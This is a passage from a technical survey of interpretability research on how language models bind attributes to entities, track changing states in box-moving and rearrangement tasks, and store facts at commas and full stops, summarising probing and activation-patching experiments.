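To test these directions, they swapped only this part of two names' hidden states in texts about three people. The model then switched those two people's countries. This worked even when one of them was the third person, although $H$ came from texts about only two people. Another method, which searches for the subspace by gradient descent, could switch the countries of the first and second person but not those of the second and third.

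### How well the lookup does

Feng and colleagues trained the content probes on rigid templates and tested them on harder texts, which GPT-3.5 produced by rewriting each template as a short story and translating the story into Spanish. They also used some stories and Spanish texts to set the thresholds $h$, although they trained the probes only on templates. For comparison, they asked the model about each person. In the table, overlap is the number of propositions in both the decoded and correct sets, divided by the number in either.

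| Texts | Probes: overlap | Probes: all six right | Questions: overlap | Questions: all six right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.99 | 97% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Stories | 0.90 | 55% | 0.98 | 93% |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 26% | 0.78 | 40% |

When 50 random directions replaced the binding directions, the overlap on templates fell to 0.33, which is what assigning each value to a person by coin toss would typically give. Three of the six values would go to the right person and the other three would produce wrong propositions, so the overlap would be 3 out of 9.

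Most of the failures on harder texts seem to come from the probes misidentifying content. In the Spanish stories, the food probe found exactly the right foods in 58 percent of texts, while the probes for names, countries and occupations were exactly right in 92, 88 and 74 percent. If these errors were independent, all four probes would be right together in about 35 percent of texts, so other errors would account for only the modest further drop to the actual 26 percent. The same calculation for the English stories gives 68 percent, compared with an actual 55.

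The decoded propositions were more faithful to the text than the model's answers in three adverse settings: an instruction to answer the opposite, fine-tuning to answer wrongly in Spanish, and texts that contradict gender stereotypes.

With three people in the text, however, the binding similarity doesn't clearly separate the second from the third, even though swaps between them work. It also depends partly on order. Feng and colleagues wrote texts that introduce Alice and Bob as friends and continue "The latter lives in Germany. The former lives in France." The lookup got both propositions right in 44 percent of these. Independent guesses would get 25 percent, and matching people to countries in order of mention would get none. In most of the failures, the lookup assigned both countries to the same person. Forbidding this raised the score to 76 percent.

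### Pointers to an earlier token

The dependence on order suggests that the label 2 in $b(2)$ may mean "second". According to *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Dai and others found in 2024 that a small subspace encodes the order of entities and attributes, and that changes within it link an entity to a different attribute. A label that means "second" is compatible with position independence, because moving Bob's hidden state to another position doesn't change the label it already contains.

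Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model uses such marks to reach an answer. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob takes beer, then Carla takes coffee, and the model is asked what Carla thinks her container holds. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the character and container tokens carry their own order marks in layers 20 to 34. By layers 33 to 38, each drink's token holds copies of the marks for its character and container, and its own mark as the first or second drink.

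The question then triggers what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback, which they describe with terms from computing. The copy of Carla's mark at "coffee" is an address, and the information beside it is the payload. The model also copies Carla's mark from the question to the last token of the prompt, where it serves as a pointer. An attention head compares the pointer, as a query, with the addresses, as keys. The best match is at "coffee", so the head copies the payload from there.

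The model looks back twice. The first lookback retrieves only the mark "second drink". The second uses this mark as a new pointer and retrieves the word "coffee".

An experiment with a third possible answer supports this two-step account. Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and takes tea, then copied the hidden state of the last token from that run into the run on the original story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the hidden state contained the word itself. When they copied it in layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. A hidden state that means "first drink" explains this, because the first drink in the original story is beer. All 80 test stories had only two characters, and the model answered all of them correctly without intervention, so the result describes the model's method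 only in cases where it succeeds.

### When there are twenty pairs

Order works well for telling two or three pairs apart but poorly for twenty. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found two ways of retrieving an entity besides order in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The positional mechanism uses order, as in the stories about drinks. The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question, so a question about Ann retrieves the food that has a trace of "Ann" next to it. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that an entity's token produces and that leads back to the same token.

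To tell the mechanisms apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of texts for which each mechanism would produce a different answer. In the first text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. They copied the hidden state of the last token from the second run into the first, at a layer where the model had collected the information it needed to retrieve the answer but had not yet retrieved it.

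| What the copied hidden state carries | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| Position: the second pair | jam |
| Word in the question: Ann | ale |
| Pointer to the answer: pie | pie |

With 20 groups of entities, position almost entirely determined the answer for groups at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of Gemma-2-2B's answers. Many of the answers that none of the mechanisms predicted came from neighboring groups, as if the model represented position only roughly.

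Word order determines which of the other two mechanisms fills the gap. In "Tim loves tea", the token "tea" can attend to "Tim" and store a trace of it, which the model can use to find "tea" when asked about Tim. The causal mask prevents "Tim" from storing a trace of "tea", which comes later. The model therefore can't use such a trace to answer "Who loves tea?" and uses the reflexive pointer instead.

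The reflexive pointer could be mistaken for the answer itself, since both lead to "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues ruled this out by changing the second text so that its answer was "cod", which doesn't occur in the first. The copied hidden state then didn't produce "cod", but the state copied one layer later did, because the model had retrieved the word by then.

They combined the three signals into a formula for the score of group $i$:

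$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\, \mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The three mechanisms select groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. The positional term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ depends on $i_P$, while each of the other two terms is a single spike whose weight depends on the group. On Gemma-2-2B, the similarity between the predicted probabilities and the model's was 0.95, where 1 means identical. Predictions based on exact position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all groups as equally likely. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also separates the match between queries and keys into parts for order and word identity, and the word identity part needs more dimensions.

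### More than one fact of the same kind

The lookup of Feng and colleagues would fail on "Alice was born in Laos and lives in Peru." Both countries are linked to Alice, but the country probe can express only one predicate, so the lookup cannot distinguish her birthplace from her residence. The model must also mark how each country relates to her.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts with several relations per person. In one, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. They gave every city two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation, in order of introduction:

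| | Relation 1: comes from | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Person 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

They then fitted a linear map from the hidden state at each city's token to its two numbers. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, two to five directions were enough for an almost perfect fit. The hidden states form a grid when plotted along the two strongest directions. The person changes along one axis and the relation along the other.

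Interventions show that the models use this grid. Dai and colleagues gave the model an example pair, Sean and Phoenix, and asked it to complete Jose with the corresponding city, Austin. When they shifted the relation number in the example from 1 to 2, the original answer's score fell and the score of the answer in the next column rose. Disturbing the hidden states along the grid's directions lowered accuracy sharply, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

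However, the numbers on the relation axis reflect meaning as well as order, since "works as" and "serves as" produce similar codes and "hates being" is far from both. There is also no single grid for all subjects. A map fitted on one kind of text often failed on another until Dai and colleagues added a constant shift to the hidden states. Their texts are synthetic, and they don't explain how the model computes the numbers.

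### Who did what to whom

Binding also distinguishes "the doctor treated the nurse" from "the nurse treated the doctor". Both entities are people and the verb is the same, so only the roles differ. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a probe can read the roles from three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. The test sentences varied word order and construction independently of role, so a probe couldn't succeed by always choosing the person mentioned first.

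They were mainly interested in a small part of the hidden state, called the workspace, that Gurnee and others (2026) had found could be translated into words. Some researchers hope to monitor models by reading the workspace. But a list of active words such as "model", "user" and "deceive" doesn't show who plans to deceive whom.

At the last token of the sentence, a linear probe on the full hidden state identified the roles with 98 to 99 percent accuracy. A probe on only the workspace, the part of the hidden state that is easy to put into words, scored 57 to 59 percent, where chance is 50. A probe on a random subspace of the same size scored slightly higher, at 59 to 64 percent. The workspace therefore contains almost none of the role information at that token.

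That high accuracy applies to word pairs that also appeared in the probe's training data. When Dawlah and colleagues trained on two pairs, such as doctor and nurse, and tested on a third, accuracy on the full hidden state dropped to 28 percent, well below chance. They attribute this to the probing setup, but they still have not found a general direction for "the one who acts". Removing the strongest workspace directions at the entity's token lowered role accuracy in Gemma-3-27B-IT from 99 to 74 percent without similar damage to a control task, so the workspace does contribute in that model. Editing the workspace to change the roles had no specific effect, but a separate check of the editing method also failed, so the edits may have been too weak.

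### One token or two

If hidden states held only content and a binding ID, no single token's hidden state would contain the fact that Alice lives in Laos. The hidden state at "Laos" would be the same whether the first person was Alice or Bob, and the one at "Alice" would be the same whichever country she lived in.

Averaging the two vectors wouldn't help a linear probe either. Take all texts that assign Laos and Peru to Alice and Bob, in either order. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be what Alice's binding part adds to the probe's score when she is in the first or second pair, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ the same for Laos. The proposition is true when both are in the same pair, so for some threshold $t$ the probe needs

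$$p_1 + q_1 > t, \quad p_2 + q_2 > t, \quad p_1 + q_2 < t, \quad p_2 + q_1 < t$$

This is impossible, because the first two sums and the last two add up to the same total. A probe has to multiply the two vectors, as the binding similarity does. (The 2021 probe averaged the mentions of both entities and still recovered many relations, which suggests that BART and T5 store at least some of them more directly.)

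On the binding-ID account, a model represents each entity and each attribute at the tokens that name it, and links them into a fact only by giving them matching binding IDs. A probe that reads one token at a time could therefore fail at every token even if the model has the fact.

Real hidden states hold somewhat more. If "tea" contains a trace of Tim, as the lexical mechanism requires, then the later of the two tokens already has everything needed for the proposition. Feng and Steinhardt also found a task in which the model doesn't use binding IDs. They gave a 13-billion-parameter version of Tulu a film review to classify, preceded by two options such as "A: Negative" and "C: Positive". In a second prompt, the letters were swapped. Copying the hidden states of the suffix "ative" and the white space after it from one prompt to the other reversed the model's choice of letter almost completely.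 These tokens are identical in both prompts and the option has the same place in the list, so a binding ID would have been the same too, and the hidden states must have contained the letter itself.

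## Do left-to-right models update an entity's tokens when its state changes?

In the binding experiments, the facts never changed. If Alice, who lives in Laos, moves to Peru, a left-to-right model can't change the hidden state at "Laos", because the causal mask prevents later words from affecting it. The model can record the move only at the words that report it or at later words. It might store Alice's current state there, or it might store each report separately and combine them when asked where she lives.

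Tang and colleagues looked for such an account in two pretrained models, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, using a variant of Kim and Schuster's box task.

### Seven boxes and a hundred objects

One of their texts begins with an apple in Box 0, a peach in Box 1, a clock and a jar in Box 2, and one object in each of the other four boxes. Then somebody puts a watch into Box 1, removes the jar from Box 2 and moves the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model should continue with the peach, the watch and the apple.

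The objects come from a list of 100, and Tang and colleagues trained 100 probes of each kind, one per object. The first three kinds all read the hidden state at the final "the". A global probe predicts which box its object is in, if any. A local probe predicts only whether the object is in the box that the question names. A mention probe predicts whether the object occurs in the text at all. For the example, the correct labels are these:

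| Object | Global: which box? | Local: in Box 1? | Mention: in the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| peach, watch, apple | Box 1 | yes | yes |
| clock | Box 2 | no | yes |
| television, brain, book, pin | Boxes 3, 4, 5, 6 | no | yes |
| jar | none | no | yes |
| the other 91 objects | none | no | no |

If the model keeps a running record of all the boxes through the end of the text, the global probes should succeed whichever box the question is about. If it gathers facts about a box only after the question mentions that box, only the local probes should succeed.

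Most labels are "none" or "no", so Tang and colleagues also scored the probes on mentioned objects alone. Global probes that always answered "none" would be correct for 92 of the 100 objects in the example, but for only one of the nine mentioned, the jar. On mentioned objects, the local probes for CodeLlama-13B came near 0.9, while the global ones stayed below 0.3 at every layer. The mention probes also did well, so the final hidden state contains information about objects outside Box 1, but that information isn't sorted by box. Results for Llama-3.1-70B were similar.

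This is good evidence against a complete record at the last token of the input. But a model might store the contents of Box 2 at the last token that mentions Box 2 and not copy them to the end of a question about Box 1, because they aren't needed to answer it.

### The box number in each operation

Tang and colleagues therefore trained another set of local probes at the box numbers inside the operations to predict what the numbered box contains at that point in the text.

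| Box number in | Correct contents |
|---|---|
| "Put the watch into Box 1" | peach, watch |
| "Remove the jar from Box 2" | clock |
| "Move the apple in Box 0" | nothing |
| "to Box 1" | peach, watch, apple |

The box number always comes after the object, so the number's token can attend to all the information needed for these answers. The causal mask therefore wouldn't explain a failure of the probes here.

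On mentioned objects, these probes were right 88 percent of the time for CodeLlama-13B, only one point less than the local probes at the final "the". This accuracy is misleading because most mentioned objects are in some other box. In the example, a probe that always answered "not present" would never find an object, but it would be correct for seven, eight, nine and six of the nine objects at the four box numbers, or 83 percent overall.

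Two other measures, recall and precision, show the problem. Recall is the share of the objects actually in a box that the probe finds. Precision is the share of the objects the probe places in a box that are actually there. The last column below, calculated from these two measures, gives the number of objects the probe wrongly places in a box for every 100 that are actually in one.

| Model and token | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | False alarms per 100 objects present |
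|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in operation | 88% | 29% | 13% | 194 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, box number in operation | 85% | 51% | 15% | 289 |
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in question | 77% | 36% | 9% | 364 |
| CodeLlama-13B, final "the" | 89% | 63% | 57% | 48 |

When the CodeLlama probe is applied to the box number in an operation, it misses most of the objects in the box, and seven out of eight objects it reports are wrong. When it is applied to the final "the", it finds more than twice as many, and more than half of those it reports are correct. Accuracy hides this difference because correct "not present" answers far outnumber all the others. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the contents of a box only after the question.

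However, the evidence from the operations is incomplete. These probes read only the last layer, because the probes at the final "the" had worked best around there. But the final "the" comes just before the name of an object, so the last layer there has to contain information about objects. The box number in an operation is usually followed by a full stop, so the model may have had the contents of the box in a middle layer and dropped them by the last.

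In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) probed layer 14, a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at the full stop of every sentence in short stories where people carry objects between rooms. A linear probe identified an object's location correctly in 42.0 percent of cases, with seven possible answers (six rooms or unknown). So a running record of objects' locations isn't easy to read there either.

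A more complex decoder reached 98.1 percent on the same hidden states. It predicts where each person is and who holds each object, carries these predictions from sentence to sentence, and gives every held object the same location as its holder. But when Liu gave this decoder only the starting vectors of the words in the current sentence, which contain nothing about earlier sentences, it scored 98.5 percent. The decoder can do the tracking by itself, so its high score is no evidence that Qwen does any.

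### One change after another, or all together

Without a running record, the model has to apply the changes at the end, but it could still apply them in order. At the final "the", an early layer might hold the original contents of Box 1 (the peach), a later layer the peach and the watch, and an even later layer all three objects. Tang and colleagues trained probes for each of these states at every layer. If the model applied the changes in order, the probes for older states should be most accurate in earlier layers.

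The probes for older states worked best at about the same layers as those for the final state, but less well. This pattern held for both models and for different numbers of operations on the box, and Tang and colleagues conclude that the model combines the operations in parallel. The test isn't very sensitive, because successive states are so similar. The first and last contents of Box 1 differ by just two objects, so a probe for the first state can get most labels right by reading the last, which would make a small peak in accuracy at earlier layers hard to see.

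Another possible objection is that a model that can't do the task has no tracking method to find. With no solved examples in the prompt, CodeLlama-13B listed the exact contents of a non-empty box in only 12.6 percent of texts with one operation on that box, and 2.4 percent with seven. Tang and colleagues partly address this by using only correctly answered texts in the layer experiment. The objection is harder to answer for the larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, because it was probed without solved examples, and it does much better with them. With two examples in the prompt, it got 91.3 percent right after one operation and 57.3 percent after seven, compared with 28.8 and 26.4 percent without them. Nobody has checked whether it also represents the boxes' contents more accurately when it performs well.

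### Putting an object into a box

When the model does answer correctly, it retrieves the peach from the opening description and the watch from the operation that introduced it. Tang and colleagues traced both through the attention heads of CodeLlama-13B by replacing the output of individual heads with their output on a text about different objects. In both cases, they found four steps:

1. At the box number next to the object, heads in early layers collect the object's place in the order of objects.
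2. At the box number in the question, heads in middle layers attend to the earlier occurrence of the same number and copy that place.
3. At the final "the", other heads in middle layers take it over from the question's box number.
4. Heads in later layers use it to attend to the object itself and raise the score of its name.

This is much like the lookback that Prakash and colleagues found when a model processed stories about drinks. They suggest that a model learns this because it can't predict during training which questions will come later in the text, so it stores addresses alongside information that may become useful instead of computing every possible answer.

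The description and the operation use mostly different heads for the first two steps, although the heads in the first step do the same job and can replace one another. The third and fourth steps share more heads. So the operation creates a second entry for Box 1 instead of adding the watch to the existing one, and the model has to find both. In texts with one such operation, CodeLlama-13B usually listed only the objects from the description or only the one from the operation, and gave the complete answer about 19 percent of the time. A model that merged the two entries as it read should make this mistake less often.

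### Taking it out again

Removal is harder to trace because a correct answer leaves a word out. Tang and colleagues compared each text with the same text minus the removal. Adding the removal raised the scores of most objects as possible next words, but the removed object's score rose less, so that object fell in the ranking. Surprisingly, it also fell, though less far, when the removal was from a box the question didn't ask about.

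To find the cause, Tang and colleagues trained probes to classify each pair of box and object as never together, together, or separated by a removal. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", both "jar" and "2" encode that the jar has left Box 2, most clearly around layers 5 to 10. This information stays within the phrase. Probes trained at a box number to classify all the pairs mentioned up to that point scored close to the chance level of 33 percent.

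They then erased the mark at one of the two tokens, one layer at a time. If $W$ contains the weights of the probe, the edit can be written as

$$h' = h - W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{+}\,W h$$

where $+$ denotes the pseudoinverse. This makes $Wh'$ zero, so the probe can no longer detect anything, and leaves the rest of the hidden state alone. Erasing the mark at "jar" in an early layer made the model list the jar again. Erasing it at "2" had no such effect, although the probe could read the mark there just as well or better. So of two tokens from which a probe can read the same fact, the model uses only one.

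Tang and colleagues describe the mark at the object as a global suppression tag. It makes the word "jar" less likely in an answer about any box, instead of recording that one jar has left one box. This never causes an error in the standard box texts, because each object occurs only once. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which the tag should cause errors. The table gives the percentage of texts in which the object was wrongly missing from the answer, and the percentage of these errors that disappeared when the tag was erased at the best layer.

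| Situation | Missing: CodeLlama-13B | Missing: Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired: CodeLlama-13B | Repaired: Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, but the text removes it from Box 0 | 84 | 49 | 66 | 59 |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56 | 27 | 73 | 74 |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it into Box 0 | 62 | 1 | 24 | 50 |

The questions are about Box 3 in the first two rows and Box 0 in the third.

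The two pills are the clearest test. A person who reads "Remove the hat from Box 0" when the hat is in Box 3 might assume that the writer named the wrong box, and also leave out the hat. No such excuse is available for the second pill, yet CodeLlama-13B omits it more than half the time. The peach separates the two models. CodeLlama-13B often ignores the fact that somebody put it back, whereas Llama-3.1-70B almost never does, so the larger model must weigh the later operation against the tag in some way. (Its 50 percent repair rate in that row rests on only a few failures.)

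Erasing the tag is at best a partial repair. It would lower CodeLlama-13B's failure rate for the misplaced hat from 84 to about 29 percent, but the same edit also brought back the jar after a valid removal, so one would have to know beforehand which removals to cancel. The rest of the mechanism is also unclear. In most of the models Tang and colleagues compared, an object dropped further in rank when the question was about the box it had left. This suggests a second, box-specific kind of suppression that is too weak to prevent the errors.

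### Small models that compute the state

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found a different method in models they had fine-tuned specifically to track state. These were small GPT-2 and Pythia models, mostly one with 160 million parameters. Each input is a sequence of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, and the model has to output the current order after each rearrangement.

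The obvious method is to apply the rearrangements one by one, but each step needs the result of the previous one and so takes another layer. A hundred rearrangements would take about a hundred layers. A faster method uses the fact that they can be grouped freely, as in $a_1a_2a_3a_4 = (a_1a_2)(a_3a_4)$. Each layer then combines two neighboring stretches, so that after layer $\ell$ the hidden state at position $t$ holds

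$$h_{t,\ell} = a_{t-2^{\ell}+1} \cdots a_t$$

leaving out anything before the first rearrangement. For four of them, the grid looks like this:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | $a_4$ |
| Layer 1 | $a_1$ | $a_1a_2$ | $a_2a_3$ | $a_3a_4$ |
| Layer 2 | $a_1$ | $a_1a_2$ | $a_1a_2a_3$ | $a_1a_2a_3a_4$ |

The stretches double in length at each layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements.

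The trained models behaved much like this. The share of positions at which a linear probe could read the current order grew roughly exponentially with depth, as the method predicts. In some models, the probe could detect in early layers whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders. The rest of the answer emerged over later layers. Li, Guo and Andreas found no sign of the one-by-one method.

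These models also have a causal mask, and in their upper layers each position holds the correct order of the objects at that point in the sequence. A left-to-right transformer can therefore keep a running record. In the middle layers, a position can hold an intermediate result instead. At layer 1, position 4 contains the combined effect of the last two rearrangements, which isn't the order of the objects at any time. A probe for the current state would fail there, even though the model is partway through computing that state.

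### Why the box models don't do the same

Tang and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the texts, which name every object that an operation affects. In the box task, an object's location depends only on the last phrase that names it. The last phrase that names the apple moves it to Box 1, so its earlier location doesn't matter. A model can look up such phrases in parallel without needing the intermediate states. In the shell game, an object's final location depends on both the last rearrangement and where the object was before it. An instruction to swap the contents of two boxes would create the same dependence, but Tang and colleagues' box task has no such instruction.

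*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for variables in computer programs. Giving a variable a new fixed value is easier to track than increasing it by 5 or swapping it with another variable, because the new value doesn't depend on the old one. By this standard, the box operations are the easier kind. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash all did well when variables only received fixed values. With increments or swaps, their accuracy fell to chance once the inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. Good results on the box task are therefore weak evidence that a model can track state when a lookup isn't enough.

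The stories that Drożdż and Heilbron used in August 2026 can be solved by lookup too. In one, Sophia moves a key from a basket to a box and then moves a photo, and the question is where the key is. The last clause that mentions the key gives the answer. Models got steadily better with size at preferring a continuation that takes the object from the right place over one that takes it from a wrong place. Pythia models rose from 53.5 percent correct at 70 million parameters to 89.6 percent at 12 billion. People got 79.3 percent on a comparable forced choice.

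Drożdż and Heilbron also varied which object the question was about. People did not do reliably worse when that object came up earlier in the story. They were less accurate when the story had more objects and moves, but the 70-billion-parameter models were not. This could mean that these models keep a better record than people do, or that they don't need one because attention gives them access to the whole text.

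Training is another likely reason. Li, Guo and Andreas gave their models the correct order after every rearrangement, whereas ordinary text rarely spells out the current state. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on Python sessions of 64 commands that shuffle five variables, and varied how often print statements revealed part of the result. When the commands were simple swaps, the model learned the task if print statements were frequent, but quickly lost the ability as they became rarer. When the commands were full rearrangements, it failed as soon as there were any gaps between print statements.

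Siems and colleagues also trained a model whose layers carry a running state along the text, similar to those in hybrid models. It learned to track full rearrangements from sessions of up to 64 commands with a print statement at least every eight commands, and it still tracked them reliably in sessions of 128 commands with a print statement every 16. A transformer of the same size did not learn the task. Rarely seeing explicit states in training text therefore seems to hurt transformers in particular.

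### What the causal mask explains

In a left-to-right model, the causal mask fully explains why the hidden state at the first "peach" never changes when somebody later moves the peach. The old fact stays at that token, and a later token has to outweigh it. The encoders that Li and colleagues probed in 2021 have no such mask, and their hidden states at a beaker's opening description reflect at least the later fact that the beaker is empty.

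The errors of larger models are consistent with this. *When Context Changes* (2026) describes prompts that repeatedly assign new values to one variable among unrelated lines. In 331 of 333 failures, the model returned one of the variable's own earlier values, so it had found the right variable but picked the wrong value. The length of the text was not the problem, because models of about 70 billion parameters still failed after 64 assignments but correctly answered every prompt of the same length that had no reassignments.

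Probes on the box number in an operation fail to recover what the box now contains. The task, the training and the decision to probe only the last layer are better explanations for this than the mask. All the information needed is available at that token, and the small models show that a transformer can compute a state under the same mask.

The position of the question also matters. It always came last in the box texts, so at each operation the model would have had to track all seven boxes to be sure of having the right one. Saying at the start of the text that the question will be about Box 1 would remove this difficulty without changing the mask. If probes at the operations then recovered the contents of Box 1, the late question would explain the earlier failure. If they still failed, the model would be relying on lookup even where it could easily have kept a record.

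## Which other tokens carry facts about an entity?

When a text says that somebody takes the key out of the chest, a left-to-right model can record the change only at the tokens that report it or at later ones. Some of these tokens mention neither the key nor the chest. In "You pick up the key." the full stop comes last, so its hidden state can reflect the whole sentence, even though a full stop means little by itself. Probes have found information about entities at such tokens and at ordinary words near an entity's name.

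### Neighboring words

In *Spying on your neighbors*, Klafka and Ettinger (2020) ran an early search of this kind on five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge". They trained a classifier on the vector at each word to predict a feature of another word, such as whether a noun was singular or plural, masculine or feminine, or animate or inanimate. They tested BERT, the first GPT and ELMo (a recurrent network), which all date from 2018 and are now of historical interest.

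A word's form can reveal a fact about another word. For example, the present-tense verb "question", without an "s", reveals a plural subject. Klafka and Ettinger therefore used only past-tense verbs when they probed for the subject's number. As a check, they ran the same classifiers on GloVe, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. These classifiers scored at chance on every word except the one whose property was being probed, so any success on the other words with a contextual model had to come from context.

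Classifiers trained on GPT's vectors also scored at chance before the subject, because the causal mask blocks information from later words. From the subject onward, they could read its number and gender almost perfectly at every word, with a slight decline toward the end. They could tell whether the subject was animate more accurately at the verb and the object than at the subject itself. The vector at the object noun even contained more information about the subject than about the object. This may be partly because these vectors come from GPT's last layer, which is used to predict the next word. The layer below gave the same overall pattern. In BERT, the number of both nouns was easy to read throughout the sentence, but away from the subject a classifier got the subject's gender right only about 75 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50.

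These results mostly held in longer sentences such as "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge", so closeness doesn't explain them. The neighboring tokens carried less information about which word the subject was. Classifiers choosing among 30 nouns did far better than chance but made many mistakes.

Klafka and Ettinger only read the vectors, so their results don't show whether BERT or GPT uses the subject's number at "judge". They also tested fixed features of words, not states that change. But their results weaken the common inference that a fact is absent elsewhere if a probe finds it at the entity's own words. If features of a noun are usually readable at its neighbors, the probe's success is no evidence of that absence. Similarly, in newer models, Orgad and colleagues detected wrong answers best at the last token of the answer, but about as well at the token after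 it.

### What can be read from a full stop

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how much of a sentence is in the vector at its full stop. They took this vector from seven language models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the sentence from it alone. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", of which about 100,000 were possible, the reconstruction was perfect for every model at all five layers tested. The full stop therefore carries who helped whom, as well as which two people the sentence mentions. Sentences with more varied grammar were harder, but typically more than half were still reconstructed word for word.

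Full stops are also better for this purpose than most other tokens. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, combined a token's hidden states from all layers into a single vector $e_i$ and trained a copy of the language model to reconstruct the preceding text from it. The score is

$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

so a low value means that the earlier words are easy to recover. On passages from Wikipedia, punctuation and determiners such as "the" had the lowest scores, and nouns were among the worst. This held across the OPT, Phi and Llama families. A noun's vector has to represent the noun, which may leave less room for other content. The result concerns the preceding text in general, though, and a noun could be a poor place to find the last paragraph and still a good one to find facts about the thing it names.

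Both of these experiments only read the vectors, and they used decoders much more powerful than a linear probe. Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted punctuation from the text. This lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 43.0 to 41.9 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and from 38.8 to 35.9 percent on BABILong, where the relevant facts are scattered through a long text. But deleting a comma removes both the ordinary help it gives a reader and anything the model would have stored at it. Separating these two effects requires leaving the comma in place and changing its hidden state.

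### Changing what a comma holds

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) uses short stories about two people. For example, one hates parties and the other loves them. Both are invited to a gala, and the text ends with "John feels very". Pythia-2.8b should then give a higher probability to "nervous" if the story said John hates parties, and to "excited" if it said he loves them.

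They replaced the vectors that attention copies from chosen tokens with those from a story that has the opposite preferences. They also froze the attention weights so that the model couldn't shift attention away from the altered tokens. The table shows how much this changed the difference between the two words' scores.

| Tokens altered | Change |
|---|---|
| Phrases such as "John hates parties", with their commas | −75% |
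| The phrases without the commas | −38% |
| The commas alone | −37% |

A comma had as much influence as all the words before it in the phrase. The separate effects of the comma and the words add up to their combined effect, so the model uses both. It relied more on punctuation when more text followed. When Tigges and colleagues ended each preference with a full stop and put irrelevant text after it, the ratio of the full stops' effect to the phrases' effect rose from 0.29 with no extra tokens to 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22.

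They then tested real film reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100 to 62 percent, where guessing gives 50. Removing it from the commas alone lowered accuracy to 82 percent. Removing random directions had almost no effect. Replacing the whole vector at each comma with an average comma vector lowered accuracy to 81 percent, only one point below the result of removing the sentiment direction there, so sentiment seems to be most of what the commas contribute to this task.

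A full stop can also carry a fact about a named entity, at least in some models. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned three small models on logic puzzles with the answers True, False and Unknown. They replaced the hidden state at the full stop of "Dave is nice." with the one from "Ben is purple." and asked whether Ben is purple. When they did this at layer 4, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered as if it had read "Ben is purple." about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent at other layers. In GPT-2, the effect also peaked at layer 4. Swapping the hidden states at the sentence's words instead worked in the earliest layers and stopped working at about the layer where swapping the full stop began to work, which suggests that the fact moves from the words to the full stop. In a 2-billion-parameter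 Gemma model, swapping the full stop had almost no effect.

Chauhan and colleagues also set hidden states to zero. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, accuracy collapsed when they zeroed the full stops and question mark, and stayed high when they zeroed all the other tokens instead. The same was true of one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and none of Gemma's. The GPT-2 result is less striking because the question mark alone was enough in the last five layers, and in the example they give, it is the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. The full stops were necessary only in the first five layers and were not sufficient in any of them.

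### Truth at the end of a statement

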